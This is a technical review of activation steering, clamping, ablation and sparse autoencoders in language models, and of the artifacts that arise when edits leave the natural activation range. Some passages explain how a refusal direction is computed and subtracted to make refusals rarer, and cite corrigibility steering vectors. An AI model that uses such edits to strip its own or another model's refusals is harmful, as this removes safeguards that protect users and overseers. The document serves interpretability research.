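# Steering and Ablation Outside a Model's Normal Activation Range: Artifacts and Safeguards

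## How activations are edited and what their normal range is

Activation editing means changing the numbers a language model computes as it runs, without changing its weights, which were set during training. Researchers edit activations to find out what a part of the model contributes, to change how the model behaves, or to stop it from using some piece of knowledge. The edited values are often ones the model would never compute from any text, which makes the results harder to interpret than they look.

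### From tokens to activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers, often several thousand long) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. It then uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for every possible next token.

Almost all current language models are transformers, which keep a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from that vector and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream equals the starting vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on model internals, calls this view central to the field because it lets researchers split a computation into the contributions of single components. Within a layer, attention moves information between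 tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each token's vector separately.

An activation is the vector a model computes at one layer for one token. Natural activations are those it computes on ordinary text without edits.

An activation function, as distinct from an activation, is a simple function that an MLP applies to each of its internal numbers. The classic one is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−2) = 0. Many newer models use smoother or more elaborate functions for the same purpose, which is to let the MLP compute more than weighted sums.

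Normalization layers rescale an activation to a standard size before it enters attention or an MLP. Like many researchers, Barez and colleagues leave these layers out of their equations, reasoning that for a fixed input the layers do little more than multiply by one number. But an edit changes the input, so it also changes that number.

A single coordinate of the residual stream rarely has a meaning a person could name. Researchers therefore train sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small separate networks that approximate an activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large set, called a dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is a feature, with a fixed direction and a value for each token that measures how much of that direction the activation contains. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries with up to 34 million features on Anthropic's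 Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features had a value above zero for a given token. One feature was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Chinese or Russian, and on pictures of it. For a token in a sentence about driving into San Francisco, such a dictionary might give a large value to the Golden Gate Bridge feature, smaller values to features for tourist attractions and transport, and zero to nearly everything else. The difference between the activation and the SAE's approximation is the reconstruction error.

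### Steering, clamping and ablation

Steering adds a direction to an activation:

x → x + αv

Additive steering replaces the activation x with x + αv, where v is the direction and α the strength. If x = (3, 1), v = (0, 1) and α = 4, the later layers receive (3, 5). A common way to find v, which Barez and colleagues describe, is to run the model on prompts that it refuses and on similar prompts that it answers, then subtract the average activation on the answered prompts from the average on the refused ones. Adding this v should make refusals more likely, and subtracting it should make them rarer. Some methods rotate x toward v instead of adding to it.

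Clamping sets a feature to a fixed value c, whatever value the input would have given it. If f is the value the dictionary computes and d is the feature's direction, then

x → x + (c − f)d

Clamping replaces the feature's activation f with c, so the size of the change varies from token to token, whereas steering adds the same amount to every token. Where the feature is inactive, f is zero and clamping is equivalent to steering with strength c. When Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its highest observed value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

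Ablation replaces the output of a component with something uninformative:

a(x) → a*, where a* does not depend on the input

The component may be an attention head, a single unit of an MLP, a whole layer or a feature. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, make the condition on a* precise: the replacement must be statistically independent of the input. Zero satisfies it. So does the component's average output, or its output on some other input picked at random. The researcher then compares the model's errors with and without the component, and takes the gap as a measure of how much the component mattered. (Setting a feature to zero is a clamp and an ablation at once. The terms overlap.)

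All of these edits can be used either to study a model or to change its behavior. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the operations are nearly the same in both uses and only the aim differs. It describes an experiment in which Tang and colleagues found units that are active mainly on Chinese text and set them to zero, after which the model answered in English. This can be treated as a finding that the model needs those units to write Chinese, or as a way to produce a model that no longer writes Chinese. Suppressing hazardous knowledge is another example of editing a model to change its behavior.

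The two uses require different standards of evidence. How an edit works may not matter to a developer who wants answers in English, but it matters to a researcher who draws conclusions about what those units do and to anyone who reports that a model has lost knowledge.

### Three ways to be out of range

A value or vector is out of range when no natural input makes the relevant function, dictionary or layer produce it. This can happen in different ways.

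Some edits set an activation to a value that no input could produce, such as −2 at the output of a ReLU, which is never negative. The feature values in Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries also come out of a ReLU, yet in one experiment they clamped a feature for errors in computer code to −5 times its observed maximum. If that maximum were 8, the clamp would be −40. Given a snippet with a misspelled variable name, the clamped model predicted the output that the code would have produced without the mistake. That result is specific enough that the edit probably didn't just break the model. But the dictionary represents "no error here" as 0, so −40 has no defined meaning, and the experiment cannot show what the feature does between 0 and 8, where it normally operates.

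Other values are possible but have never been observed. Clamping the same feature to 80 when its observed maximum is 8 gives a value that ReLU allows, since ReLU can output any positive number, but that is ten times larger than anything in the data. Such settings are common. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) cites published experiments that multiply feature values by up to 15. This upper limit is also less definite than the limit at zero, because it depends on how much text has been examined. A maximum of 8 is stronger evidence of the feature's range if it comes from ten million tokens rather than a thousand.

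Finally, values that are each normal can form a combination that never occurs naturally. Suppose that natural activations, plotted on two of their coordinates, fill a disc of radius 5 around the origin. The points (5, 0) and (0, 5) are both natural because they lie on the disc's edge. Taking the first coordinate from (5, 0) and the second from (0, 5) gives (5, 5), which is about 7.07 from the center and therefore outside the disc. A check on each coordinate's minimum and maximum would miss this, because 5 is within the normal range for both. Grant and colleagues use this example to analyze patching, in which a researcher copies part of an activation from one input into another. They prove that some mixture of this kind must fall outside the natural set for every shape except a box whose sides line up with the axes.

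Taken strictly, this last category includes almost every steering edit. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that a steered activation almost surely matches no activation that any prompt produces. All possible prompts can be listed, so their activations form a countable set of points in a continuous space, and a shifted point has probability zero of landing exactly on one of them. The proof assumes smooth activation functions and exact arithmetic, and it covers vectors built from differences of averages. Someone could deliberately choose a vector that produces another prompt's activation at one token, but the match would almost surely fail at the next token.

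The theorem applies equally to a shift of one part in a million and a shift that triples the vector's length. Mishra and colleagues also tried to recover prompts from steered activations in three small open models. The procedure, which works on natural activations, failed at the first token. But when they forced it to pick the nearest natural match, it usually returned the original prompt. Knowing that an edit is out of range in the strict sense therefore tells us almost nothing about it. How far out it goes and what the later layers do with it matter much more.

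### Why later layers are the problem

Training adjusts a model's later layers only on natural activations, so no training step rewards or corrects what they compute from other vectors. Their output may still be sensible, since neural networks often generalize reasonably well slightly beyond their training data, but it may also be noise.

Li and Janson divide the damage from an ablation into deletion and spoofing. In deletion, the model performs worse because it loses information that the component carried. In spoofing, the replacement value gives later layers false information, so they may process the input as if it were a different one, or in a way that no training input called for. Only deletion reflects what the component contributed, but an ordinary ablation experiment measures the two combined. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) warns that even zero can be a highly unusual value and so act as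 a strong signal.

Suppose a researcher sets an attention head's output to zero and accuracy on arithmetic drops from 90 to 20 percent. The head may have carried the digits, or later layers may be unable to process a zero there and would have failed on any task that depended on them. Accuracy would drop to 20 percent in both cases, so the score can't show whether the researcher has learned how the model works or only how it fails.

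An artifact is an effect of an edit that comes from out-of-range activation values rather than from the concept the edit was meant to change. This differs from a side effect, which may reflect a real connection in the model. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) studies how steering toward one behavior shifts others. Suppose steering toward politeness also makes answers longer. The extra length is a side effect if the model has learned from natural text that polite answers tend to be longer, but an artifact if a very large added vector makes the model repeat itself. The two can be hard to tell apart with strong edits, which are also the most likely to cause problems. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) lists degraded text at high steering strengths among the method's known limits.

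Grant and colleagues observe that researchers who edit activations assume the edited states are realistic for the model, often without testing this assumption. They tested three common methods, including simply replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction of them, and each produced activations that differed measurably from natural ones.

They rightly do not conclude that the methods are invalid, because some departures from the normal range have no effect on the result. If the next computation uses only the first coordinate, then (3, 1) and (3, 101) give the same result. In a real transformer, a normalization layer usually comes first, and it would shrink the 3 because the 101 makes the vector longer. Even so, much of what an edit changes can have no effect on later computation. Whether a departure does harm also depends on the claim being made. A departure that leaves the final output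 unchanged does not undermine a claim about outputs, but it may invalidate a claim about a unit halfway through the model.

An edit can produce exactly the output the researcher predicted, but through a hidden pathway, a unit or circuit that natural activations do not trigger. The experiment then appears to confirm a hypothesis about how the model normally works, even though that pathway is normally inactive. This is one reason Barez and colleagues accept successful steering as evidence that a direction influences behavior, but not as an explanation of how the model produces that behavior.

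## Which values a sparse dictionary can represent

A researcher who clamps a feature sets a number in the SAE's code, but the language model receives only the vector decoded from that code. The vector may be ordinary even when the dictionary cannot output that number, and it may be unusual even when the dictionary can. Telling these cases apart requires looking at what an SAE computes.

### Encoder, decoder and the function between them

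An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation x into a code f, and the decoder turns the code back into x̂, an approximation of x:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

W_enc is a matrix with one row per feature. A feature's pre-activation is the dot product of its row with x, plus its entry in the bias b_enc. The function σ turns pre-activations into feature values. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's value, sums the results and adds a constant vector, b_dec.

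SAEs differ mainly in the choice of σ. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, define the three common choices, which treat the pre-activations (5, 0.5, 2, −3) as follows:

| Function | Rule | Output | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Keep positive numbers, set the rest to 0 | (5, 0.5, 2, 0) | Negative values |
| JumpReLU with threshold θ = 1 | Keep numbers of at least θ, set the rest to 0 | (5, 0, 2, 0) | Negative values, and values between 0 and θ |
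| TopK with k = 1 | Keep the k largest numbers if they are positive, set the rest to 0 | (5, 0, 0, 0) | Negative values, and codes with more than k active features |

JumpReLU usually has a separate threshold for each feature. In one dictionary for the model Gemma 2 2B, the thresholds run from 1.12 to 9.86, as Mayne, Yang and Mahdi report in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024). So no feature in that dictionary can have the value 1, and only some can have the value 5. Turning a feature down from 6 to 1 therefore takes it outside the permitted range, even though its value is still positive.

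A TopK encoder allows at most k active features in a code. If k features are already active and a clamp switches on one more, the new code has k + 1, which the encoder could never output. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) note in *Beyond a Bag of Features* that a TopK dictionary can add a feature to a code that already has k only by dropping another.

### Codes and vectors

Four sets are easy to confuse: the codes σ permits, the codes the encoder outputs for some input, the vectors the decoder can produce from permitted codes, and the model's natural activations. A small example shows how they differ.

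Suppose activations have two coordinates and the dictionary has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1)/√2. On natural text, exactly one feature is active at a time. The SAE uses ReLU, its biases are zero, and the rows of its encoder are (1, 0), (−1, 1) and (−√2, 0). On natural activations, this encoder recovers the feature values exactly. Given (0, 4), for instance, it returns 4 for feature 2 and zero for the others.

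| Set | Members in the example |
|---|---|
| Permitted codes | Every triple of numbers without a negative one |
| Codes the encoder outputs | The permitted codes in which features 1 and 3 are not both active |
| Vectors the decoder can reach | The whole plane |
| Natural activations | Three rays from the origin, one along each direction |

The code (1, 0, 1) is permitted, but no input produces it, because features 1 and 3 activate only when the first coordinate has opposite signs. Real dictionaries have many more such codes. An SAE for Gemma 2 2B may compute 16,384 pre-activations from an activation of 2,304 numbers, so the pre-activations cannot vary independently.

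Now take the natural activation (2, 0), where feature 1 has the value 2, and clamp that feature to −3. The code (−3, 0, 0) is not permitted. The edited activation is (−3, 0), and the decoder can reach that vector by another route:

(−3, 0) = 3 × (0, 1) + 3√2 × (−1, −1)/√2

If the researcher re-encodes the edited activation, the SAE returns 0 for feature 1, 3 for feature 2 and about 4.24 for feature 3. Every value is permitted and the reconstruction is exact, so a check based on the SAE would not detect a problem. But the researcher meant to suppress one concept, and the new code indicates that two unrelated ones are present. The edited activation is also unnatural, because features 2 and 3 never occur together in this model's text. This situation arises in practice, since studies that suppress hazardous biology knowledge often clamp features to negative values.

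If the dictionary contained only the first two directions, no permitted code could produce (−3, 0). The same encoder rows would give feature 2 the value 3, and the reconstruction would be (0, 3), far from (−3, 0). So whether a negative clamp appears as other features, as reconstruction error or as both depends on which directions the dictionary contains.

Different dictionaries can reconstruct the same vector perfectly with different codes. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves this for activations that all lie on one line. Infinitely many TopK dictionaries reconstruct them exactly, and the directions used in one can be almost perpendicular to those used in another. The proof uses pairs of directions that tilt away from the line on opposite sides, so their sideways parts cancel. For example, the vector (3, 0) is 3 × (0.5, 0.87) + 3 × (0.5, −0.87), and tilting the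 pair differently gives another exact dictionary. Real activations vary along many more directions, which constrains the dictionary more, but a feature's value still depends on both the activation and the dictionary.

Even a permitted edit, such as adding features with positive coefficients, can switch off other features when the result is encoded again. Bolik and colleagues took activations for nouns in short sentences, added up to 2,000 randomly chosen feature directions, and scaled the sum to the length of the original activation. They then encoded the result and counted how many of the noun's original features had switched off. In the Gemma 3 models, adding directions with positive coefficients switched off many features, mostly in early and middle layers, while negative or mixed coefficients switched off few. In GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, all three kinds of addition switched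 off many features.

Features also switch off without any edit to the activations. When the same researchers put adjectives in front of a noun, changing "shovel" to "yellow shovel", for example, typically 20 to 60 percent of the features active on the noun switched off. The loss of features after an edit is therefore weak evidence of an artifact, unless more features switch off than would after an ordinary change of wording.

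### Decomposing a steering vector

A steering vector has as many coordinates as an activation, so one can run it through the encoder and see which features activate. Mayne and colleagues tested whether those features explain the vector.

Their main example was corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let people correct or change it. They used 290 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contained the same multiple-choice question, such as whether the model consents to being less helpful to users who don't pay, but one ended with the corrigible answer and the other with the alternative. The steering vector was the average activation at the corrigible answer minus the average activation at the alternative. They worked at layer 14 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, where steering had the largest effect, and used a JumpReLU dictionary of 16,384 features.

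As a comparison, they also encoded a vector of zeros. It contains no information, so any feature that comes out must be the work of the encoder's bias. The table shows every feature that was among the five strongest for either vector:

| Feature | Value for the corrigibility vector | Value for the zero vector |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
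| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |
| 12695 | 22.64 | Not in the top five |
| 15471 | Not in the top five | 11.84 |

The two vectors share four of their top five features, with nearly the same values. Someone who saw only the corrigibility column might have tried to explain how feature 4888 relates to corrigibility. Vectors for six other behaviors, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, showed the same overlap, with features 4888 and 15603 ranking first and second every time.

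This is partly because all seven steering vectors were much shorter than natural activations measured on 200,000 tokens of text, so W_enc v was small and b_enc dominated the sum. Scaling the vector up to a normal length does not solve the problem, because natural activations also contain components that are present whatever the text says. On random prompts, for example, activations point strongly against feature 4888, and the encoder's large positive bias for that feature cancels this constant part.

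Subtracting one activation from another removes the constant part, but the encoder still adds its bias. Suppose the encoder row for a feature gives −84 on one prompt and −88 on another, and the bias is 86. The pre-activations are then 2 and −2, close to zero as they should be. But the difference between the two activations gives 4, which the encoder turns into 4 + 86 = 90. Scaling the difference doesn't restore the constant part, so making it ten times longer gives 40 + 86 = 126.

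The second problem is that the SAE cannot represent negative feature values. If a feature is more active on the uncorrigible prompts than on the corrigible ones, the steering vector should contain a negative amount of it, but the SAE gives it a value of zero, as if it were irrelevant. Of the features that were active on either kind of prompt, 51.2 percent were more active on the uncorrigible ones.

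One would expect about half the differences between any two similar activations to be negative, and the percentage counts tiny differences along with large ones. Mayne and colleagues therefore also looked at the 100 features with the largest differences for each behavior and found that between 44 and 58 were negative. They caution that these counts are indicative and do not give the true decomposition of a vector. Still, the counts would have to be far off for a method that can only output positive values to represent these vectors well.

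When a dictionary can't represent a negative coefficient on one feature, it can wrongly activate another feature that points in a nearly opposite direction. Feature 14004 fires strongly on the uncorrigible answers and not on the corrigible ones, while feature 3517 rarely fires on either. Their directions have a cosine similarity of −0.82, where 1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular and −1 means opposite. Moving an activation 10 units against feature 14004 therefore moves it 8.2 units along feature 3517. When the researchers encoded the steering vector, feature 3517 was active, even though it has almost nothing to do with the prompts that produced the vector. The same thing happened to (−3, 0) in the example with three directions.

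"Less of 14004" is the better description for these prompts, but it may not be for others. Mayne and colleagues point out that the same steering vector may weaken feature 14004 where that feature is active and switch on feature 3517 where it is not. The vector alone does not determine which effect it will have, so an explanation of a steering vector may hold only for the kind of text it was tested on.

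### Encoding before subtracting

Mayne and colleagues propose encoding the two activations in each pair separately and subtracting the codes afterwards:

Δf = f(a₊) − f(a₋)

Here a₊ is the activation at the corrigible answer and a₋ is the activation at the other answer. Averaging Δf over all pairs gives each feature a value, which can be negative because the subtraction comes after σ. The encoder receives only natural activations, so its bias works as it did in training.

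The cost is that each encoding has its own reconstruction error. Writing e₊ and e₋ for the two errors, the difference between the activations is

a₊ − a₋ = W_dec Δf + (e₊ − e₋)

The decoder's bias cancels, but the reconstruction errors cancel only if the SAE misses the same things on both prompts. If it misses what distinguishes the two answers, Δf will look tidy but leave out the part of the vector that does the steering. Steering with W_dec Δf and comparing the effect with that of the original vector would test this. Mayne and colleagues left that test to later work.

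*SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* offers some evidence for the approach. Its main experiments used Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, and gradient pursuit, which keeps the dictionary but replaces the encoder with a search for a few features that add up to a given vector. Two features were enough to reconstruct a refusal direction. Encoding harmful and harmless prompts separately and taking the difference between the two sets' average codes picked out the same two features.

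Removing the reconstructed direction suppressed refusals better than removing the original one, though the test used only 100 prompts. The test also provides little evidence about negative values, because removing a direction has the same effect as removing its opposite. In Gemma and Gemma 2, the search found no small set of features that reproduced steering toward sycophancy.

One can also train a dictionary on differences from the start. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) matched each activation from one dataset with its nearest neighbor in another, subtracted, and trained a small SAE on the results. Differences are ordinary inputs for this SAE, but its values are still never negative, so "less formal" would need its own direction, separate from "more formal". The researchers found that a vector for unsafe behavior contained components related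 to refusing, and that removing these changed the model's behavior. Because the SAE's directions are new, they can't be looked up in an existing dictionary, so the researchers had to steer with each one and ask a language model to describe the effect.

### Keeping the reconstruction error

Editing a feature involves a choice about everything the SAE failed to capture. Write e for the reconstruction error, so that x = x̂ + e. If the edit changes the code from f to f′, the usual procedure decodes the new code and adds the old error back:

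x′ = W_dec f′ + b_dec + e = x + W_dec(f′ − f)

For a single feature, this is the clamping formula x + (c − f)d, which moves the activation only along d. *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the original activation, which also preserves the reconstruction error without an extra step.

Without the error, the model receives x′ − e. Suppose x = (2, 0, 1) and the dictionary captures only the first two coordinates, so that x̂ = (2, 0, 0) and e = (0, 0, 1). Clamping the first feature to 5 should give (5, 0, 1), but without the error it gives (5, 0, 0). Even clamping the feature to its existing value of 2 would erase the third coordinate. The change in the model's behavior then combines the effect of the feature with the effect of losing whatever the SAE missed at every token where the researcher runs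 the SAE.

*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) replaced activations with their unedited reconstructions and measured how well the model still predicted text. For one MLP in Pythia-1B, reconstructions from three kinds of dictionary, each with 64 active features per token, hurt prediction 21 to 25 percent as much as setting the MLP's output to zero.

In another model, SmolLM3-3B, replacing residual stream activations with a good dictionary's reconstructions raised the prediction loss (lower is better) only from 3.15 to 3.19. A dictionary whose training had become unstable raised it to 10.25, close to the 11.76 from setting the activations to zero. A reconstruction that preserves good predictions may still differ from a natural activation in other respects, which have to be measured separately.

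Keeping the reconstruction error e can leave an ablation incomplete. If a feature captures most of a concept but some of it remains in e, then setting the feature to zero and adding e back leaves that remainder in the model. Dropping e would remove the remainder, along with everything else in e. A researcher who drops e should compare the edited model with one that runs on unedited reconstructions, because a comparison with the original model would attribute the SAE's reconstruction failures to the feature.

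### Dictionaries with signed values

ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK never output negative values, but sparsity does not require this. Zhu and colleagues derive all three functions from optimization problems with a separate non-negativity condition, which they then drop. Their AbsTopK function keeps the k pre-activations farthest from zero, with their signs. With k = 2, it turns (5, 0.5, 2, −3) into (5, 0, 0, −3), while TopK returns (5, 0, 2, 0).

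Zhu and colleagues argue that many concepts have two opposite ends. A dictionary without negative values must use a separate feature for each end, with directions d and −d, or lose one end, while a signed dictionary needs only one feature with direction d. One feature they found was positive on "man" and negative on "woman" in otherwise identical sentences.

In tests on four models, the largest with 4 billion parameters, AbsTopK dictionaries had lower reconstruction error than TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries in most comparisons. AbsTopK also did better in all eight combinations of model and layer on a test of removing spurious correlations, such as a classifier's use of gender to guess profession. TopK sometimes did better, for instance on one test of removing knowledge from GPT-2.

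Zhu and colleagues also steered two models toward safer answers to harmful requests, then tested general knowledge with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. At layer 16 of Gemma 2 2B, steering lowered the MMLU score from 52.2 to 51.0 with AbsTopK, 48.5 with TopK and 48.2 with JumpReLU, while the safety scores were similar. On Qwen3-4B, AbsTopK's MMLU lead was only 0.7 points. They describe clamping as setting a feature within the reconstruction and don't mention adding the reconstruction error back. If they left it out, part of AbsTopK's advantage could come from its better reconstructions rather than its use of signed values.

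The sign-aware gated SAE of Wieciech and colleagues learns a dead zone around zero for each feature. It computes how far the activation points along or against the feature's direction, and outputs zero if the result falls inside the dead zone. Outside the dead zone, a separate formula sets the value, so most features jump straight from zero to a sizable positive or negative number. The typical jump was between 0.19 and 0.66 times the feature's usual size. Most features therefore still cannot be clamped to a very small negative value, just as features under JumpReLU cannot be clamped to a small positive one.

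With 64 active features per token, a dictionary of 16,384 signed features reconstructed activations about as well as a similar one with 32,768 unsigned features, and left far fewer features unused.

But the feature for "man" and "woman" is not typical, because the two sides of a signed feature are rarely opposites in meaning. Wieciech and colleagues used two language models as judges, giving them examples of text from each side of 150 features without saying which examples came from which side. Among the 135 features on which the judges reached a consensus, they found a coherent opposition in only two. They judged the sides unrelated for 64 percent, about the same as for sides paired at random. AbsTopK features did no better. The judges recognized two samples from the same side as related only 75 percent of the time, but that can't explain a result so close to chance.

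In steering, clamping a signed feature to a negative value may well add a different concept that shares the feature's direction, even though it may look like a way to reduce the original concept.

The same features behaved consistently when the researchers edited them. They set each feature to several values within the range it takes on natural text, from strongly negative to strongly positive, and left the reconstruction error in place. Positive settings tended to raise the probability of the words that negative settings lowered. On a scale where 1 means exactly opposite effects, the average score was 0.83. Random directions of equal length scored below −0.35, because pushing the model either way along them did similar damage. Pairs of unsigned features with nearly opposite directions also scored below zero. A signed feature can therefore be useful for steering in both directions even if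 nobody can identify what it controls.

None of this by itself makes a negative edit natural. In the example with three directions, a signed dictionary would permit the code (−3, 0, 0), but the later layers would receive the same vector (−3, 0) and compute the same result. Natural text does not produce that vector, whichever dictionary is used to describe it.

A signed dictionary can provide evidence about negative feature values that an unsigned one cannot. If a feature takes values down to −6 on natural text, researchers can look at real examples of the model operating at −4 before choosing a clamp. For many features, such examples are scarce. In the half-width dictionaries of Wieciech and colleagues, between 8 and 77 percent of features, depending on the model and the location within it, took positive values on at least 32 tokens and negative values on at least 32, with enough variation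 to measure. If a feature almost never goes negative, a signed dictionary still allows a clamp at −4, but that value is as untested as it would be in an unsigned dictionary.

Setting a feature to a value it often takes can still produce an unusual activation. Suppose a feature is often at 5 on "man" and at −5 on "woman", and a researcher sets it to −5 on the last word of "the bearded man". The other features and the reconstruction error still come from the original phrase, and there may be no text that produces them together with a value of −5.

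## Activation functions and units that are normally silent

The later layers that receive an edited vector contain nonlinear functions, which limit what each unit can output and keep many units at or near zero on ordinary text. An edit can produce values outside those limits. Even an edit that stays within them can activate a unit that ordinary text leaves off, which is harder to notice.

### Editing before and after the function

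| Function | Rule | Limits on the output |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Keep x if it is positive, otherwise output 0 | Never below 0 |
| GELU | Multiply x by the probability that a standard normal variable is below x | Never below about −0.17, reached near x = −0.75 |
| SiLU | Divide x by 1 + e^(−x) | Never below about −0.28, reached near x = −1.28 |
| Softmax | Raise e to the power of each score, then divide by the total | Never negative, and all outputs sum to 1 |

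ReLU, GELU and SiLU act on one number at a time inside an MLP, while softmax is used in attention. An attention head scores the tokens it can attend to, softmax turns the scores into weights, and the head outputs a weighted average of vectors computed from those tokens.

An edit made after the activation function can set its output to a value outside the function's range. Setting a GELU output to −2, for example, passes the next matrix a number that GELU cannot produce for any input. In attention, suppose a head's weights on three tokens are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Setting the first weight to 0 after softmax leaves weights that sum to 0.2, so the head no longer outputs an average. Lowering the first token's score far enough before softmax instead gives weights of 0, 0.5 and 0.5, which softmax could produce. But the other two tokens' weights are now five times as large, so the head's output may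 include information that previously had little effect.

An edit to the residual stream is applied before the MLP's activation function, so the function's output always stays within its usual mathematical range. But the edit can still activate a unit that is normally silent. Suppose a ReLU unit's input runs from −6 to −1 on natural text, so the unit always outputs 0. A steering vector that adds 3 to the input can raise the output to as much as 2. Since 2 is a valid ReLU output, checking against the function's range would not detect this change.

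Training changes a unit's outgoing weights in proportion to the unit's output, so if a unit always outputs 0, training never corrects its outgoing weights. Its effect may therefore be arbitrary when an edit switches it on. But the unit may be silent only on the text the researcher looked at. A unit that responds to recipes could output 0 on a million tokens of contract law and still have a sensible effect when it turns on.

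In models with GELU or SiLU, a unit that is normally silent usually has an output close to zero but not exactly zero. SiLU turns an input of −6 into about −0.015, for example, so the researcher has to choose how close to zero counts as off. Many recent models also multiply the function's output by a second, unbounded number, so the product can take any value. Setting the product to −5 therefore gives it a possible value, but −5 may still be far from anything the model computes on real text.

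### A correct answer through the wrong unit

Grant and colleagues built a small circuit in which an edit gives exactly the predicted result through a unit that natural inputs never activate. The circuit takes a state h of four numbers and computes ReLU(Wh + b), which gives the outputs of three units:

| Unit | Row of W | Entry of b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.75, 0.25, 0, 0.5) | −0.5 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | −0.5 |
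| 3 | (1, 1, −1, −1) | 0 |

The score is the sum of the three outputs. A positive score means class A, and a score of 0 means class B. Each class has two natural states. The average class-A state is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) and the average class-B state is (0, 0, 1, 0.5), so the class-A average minus the class-B average is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this difference to a class-B state is ordinary additive steering toward A.

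| State | h | Outputs of units 1, 2 and 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B, case 1, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

The edit turns both class-B states into class A, with the same two scores that natural class-A states produce. In case 2 the change runs through unit 1, which natural class-A states also use. In case 1 it runs entirely through unit 3, which is silent on all four natural states. The edit moves the fourth coordinate, naturally 0 or 1, to −0.5, and unit 3 subtracts it, giving 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5. A researcher who concluded from case 1 that the network recognizes class A along this direction would be describing a mechanism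 that the network doesn't use on any natural state.

Grant and colleagues then moved the edited state to the nearest point in the convex hull of class A, the set of all weighted averages of class-A states. Here the hull is the line segment between the two class-A states, and the nearest point is its midpoint, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). Unit 3 switches off, the score falls to 0, and the state counts as class B again. They take this as confirmation that the original effect came from leaving the natural range.

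The conclusion about unit 3 is right, but the projection is weaker evidence for it than it seems. The network never produces the midpoint, which scores 0 even though it is the average of two class-A states. Every other point on the segment scores above 0. The edited case 2 projects onto the same midpoint and also loses its effect, although it never used unit 3. If 60 percent of class-A inputs were case 1, the edit to a case-1 class-B state would still work only through unit 3, but its projection would be (0.6, 0.4, 1, 0), which scores 0.05 and counts as class A, so the edit would pass the test.

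The convex hull of natural states can include points between them that don't occur naturally, and a network may process those points differently. A more direct check is to record which units are ever active on natural inputs and see whether the edit activates any others. Grant and colleagues suggest this kind of audit as a possible safeguard, alongside projection.

### Effects that appear only in some contexts

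A hidden unit can also leave the output correct in every test a researcher happens to run and change it elsewhere. To show this, Grant and colleagues added a final layer with three classes. If u₁, u₂ and u₃ are the outputs of the units and c is a number that comes from the context, the class scores are

A = u₁ + u₂ + 0.5u₃

B = 0.25

C = u₃ + c − 1

The network picks the class with the highest score, and ties go to the earlier letter. For the edited case 1, u₃ is 0.5 and the others are 0, so A and B both score 0.25 and C scores c − 0.5. The network therefore picks A if c is at most 0.75 and C if c is larger.

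Without the edit, the same input gives B unless c exceeds 1.25, when it gives C. Natural class-A inputs switch to C at 1.25 or 1.5, depending on the case. Grant and colleagues mention only that the switch would not naturally happen below 1, but with their matrices it happens at 1.25 or more. So for values of c between 0.75 and 1.25, only the edited network outputs C. The edited case 2, which works through an ordinary unit, switches at 1.25 like a natural input.

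In a language model, c could stand for anything else in the prompt. For example, steering that looks harmless on short questions might change the answer when the conversation also contains code. Nobody can test every context, so Grant and colleagues recommend testing edits in varied contexts and reporting how far the edits push activations outside their natural range.

### When leaving the range does no harm

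Some very large changes have no effect on the next computation because they lie in a null space. The null space of a matrix W is the set of vectors v for which Wv = 0, so W(h + v) = Wh, and adding v to a state h leaves the result unchanged. In the circuit above, (2, 0, 5, −3) is such a vector. Adding 100 times this vector to the first class-A state gives (201, 0, 501, −300), which is far from any natural state, but all three units output exactly what they did before.

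Grant and colleagues call this kind of divergence harmless, but only to certain claims. The shift adds 200, −500 and 300 to the terms that unit 3 sums. These changes cancel, so they don't affect claims about unit 3's output, but they do invalidate claims about how much each weight contributes to that output.

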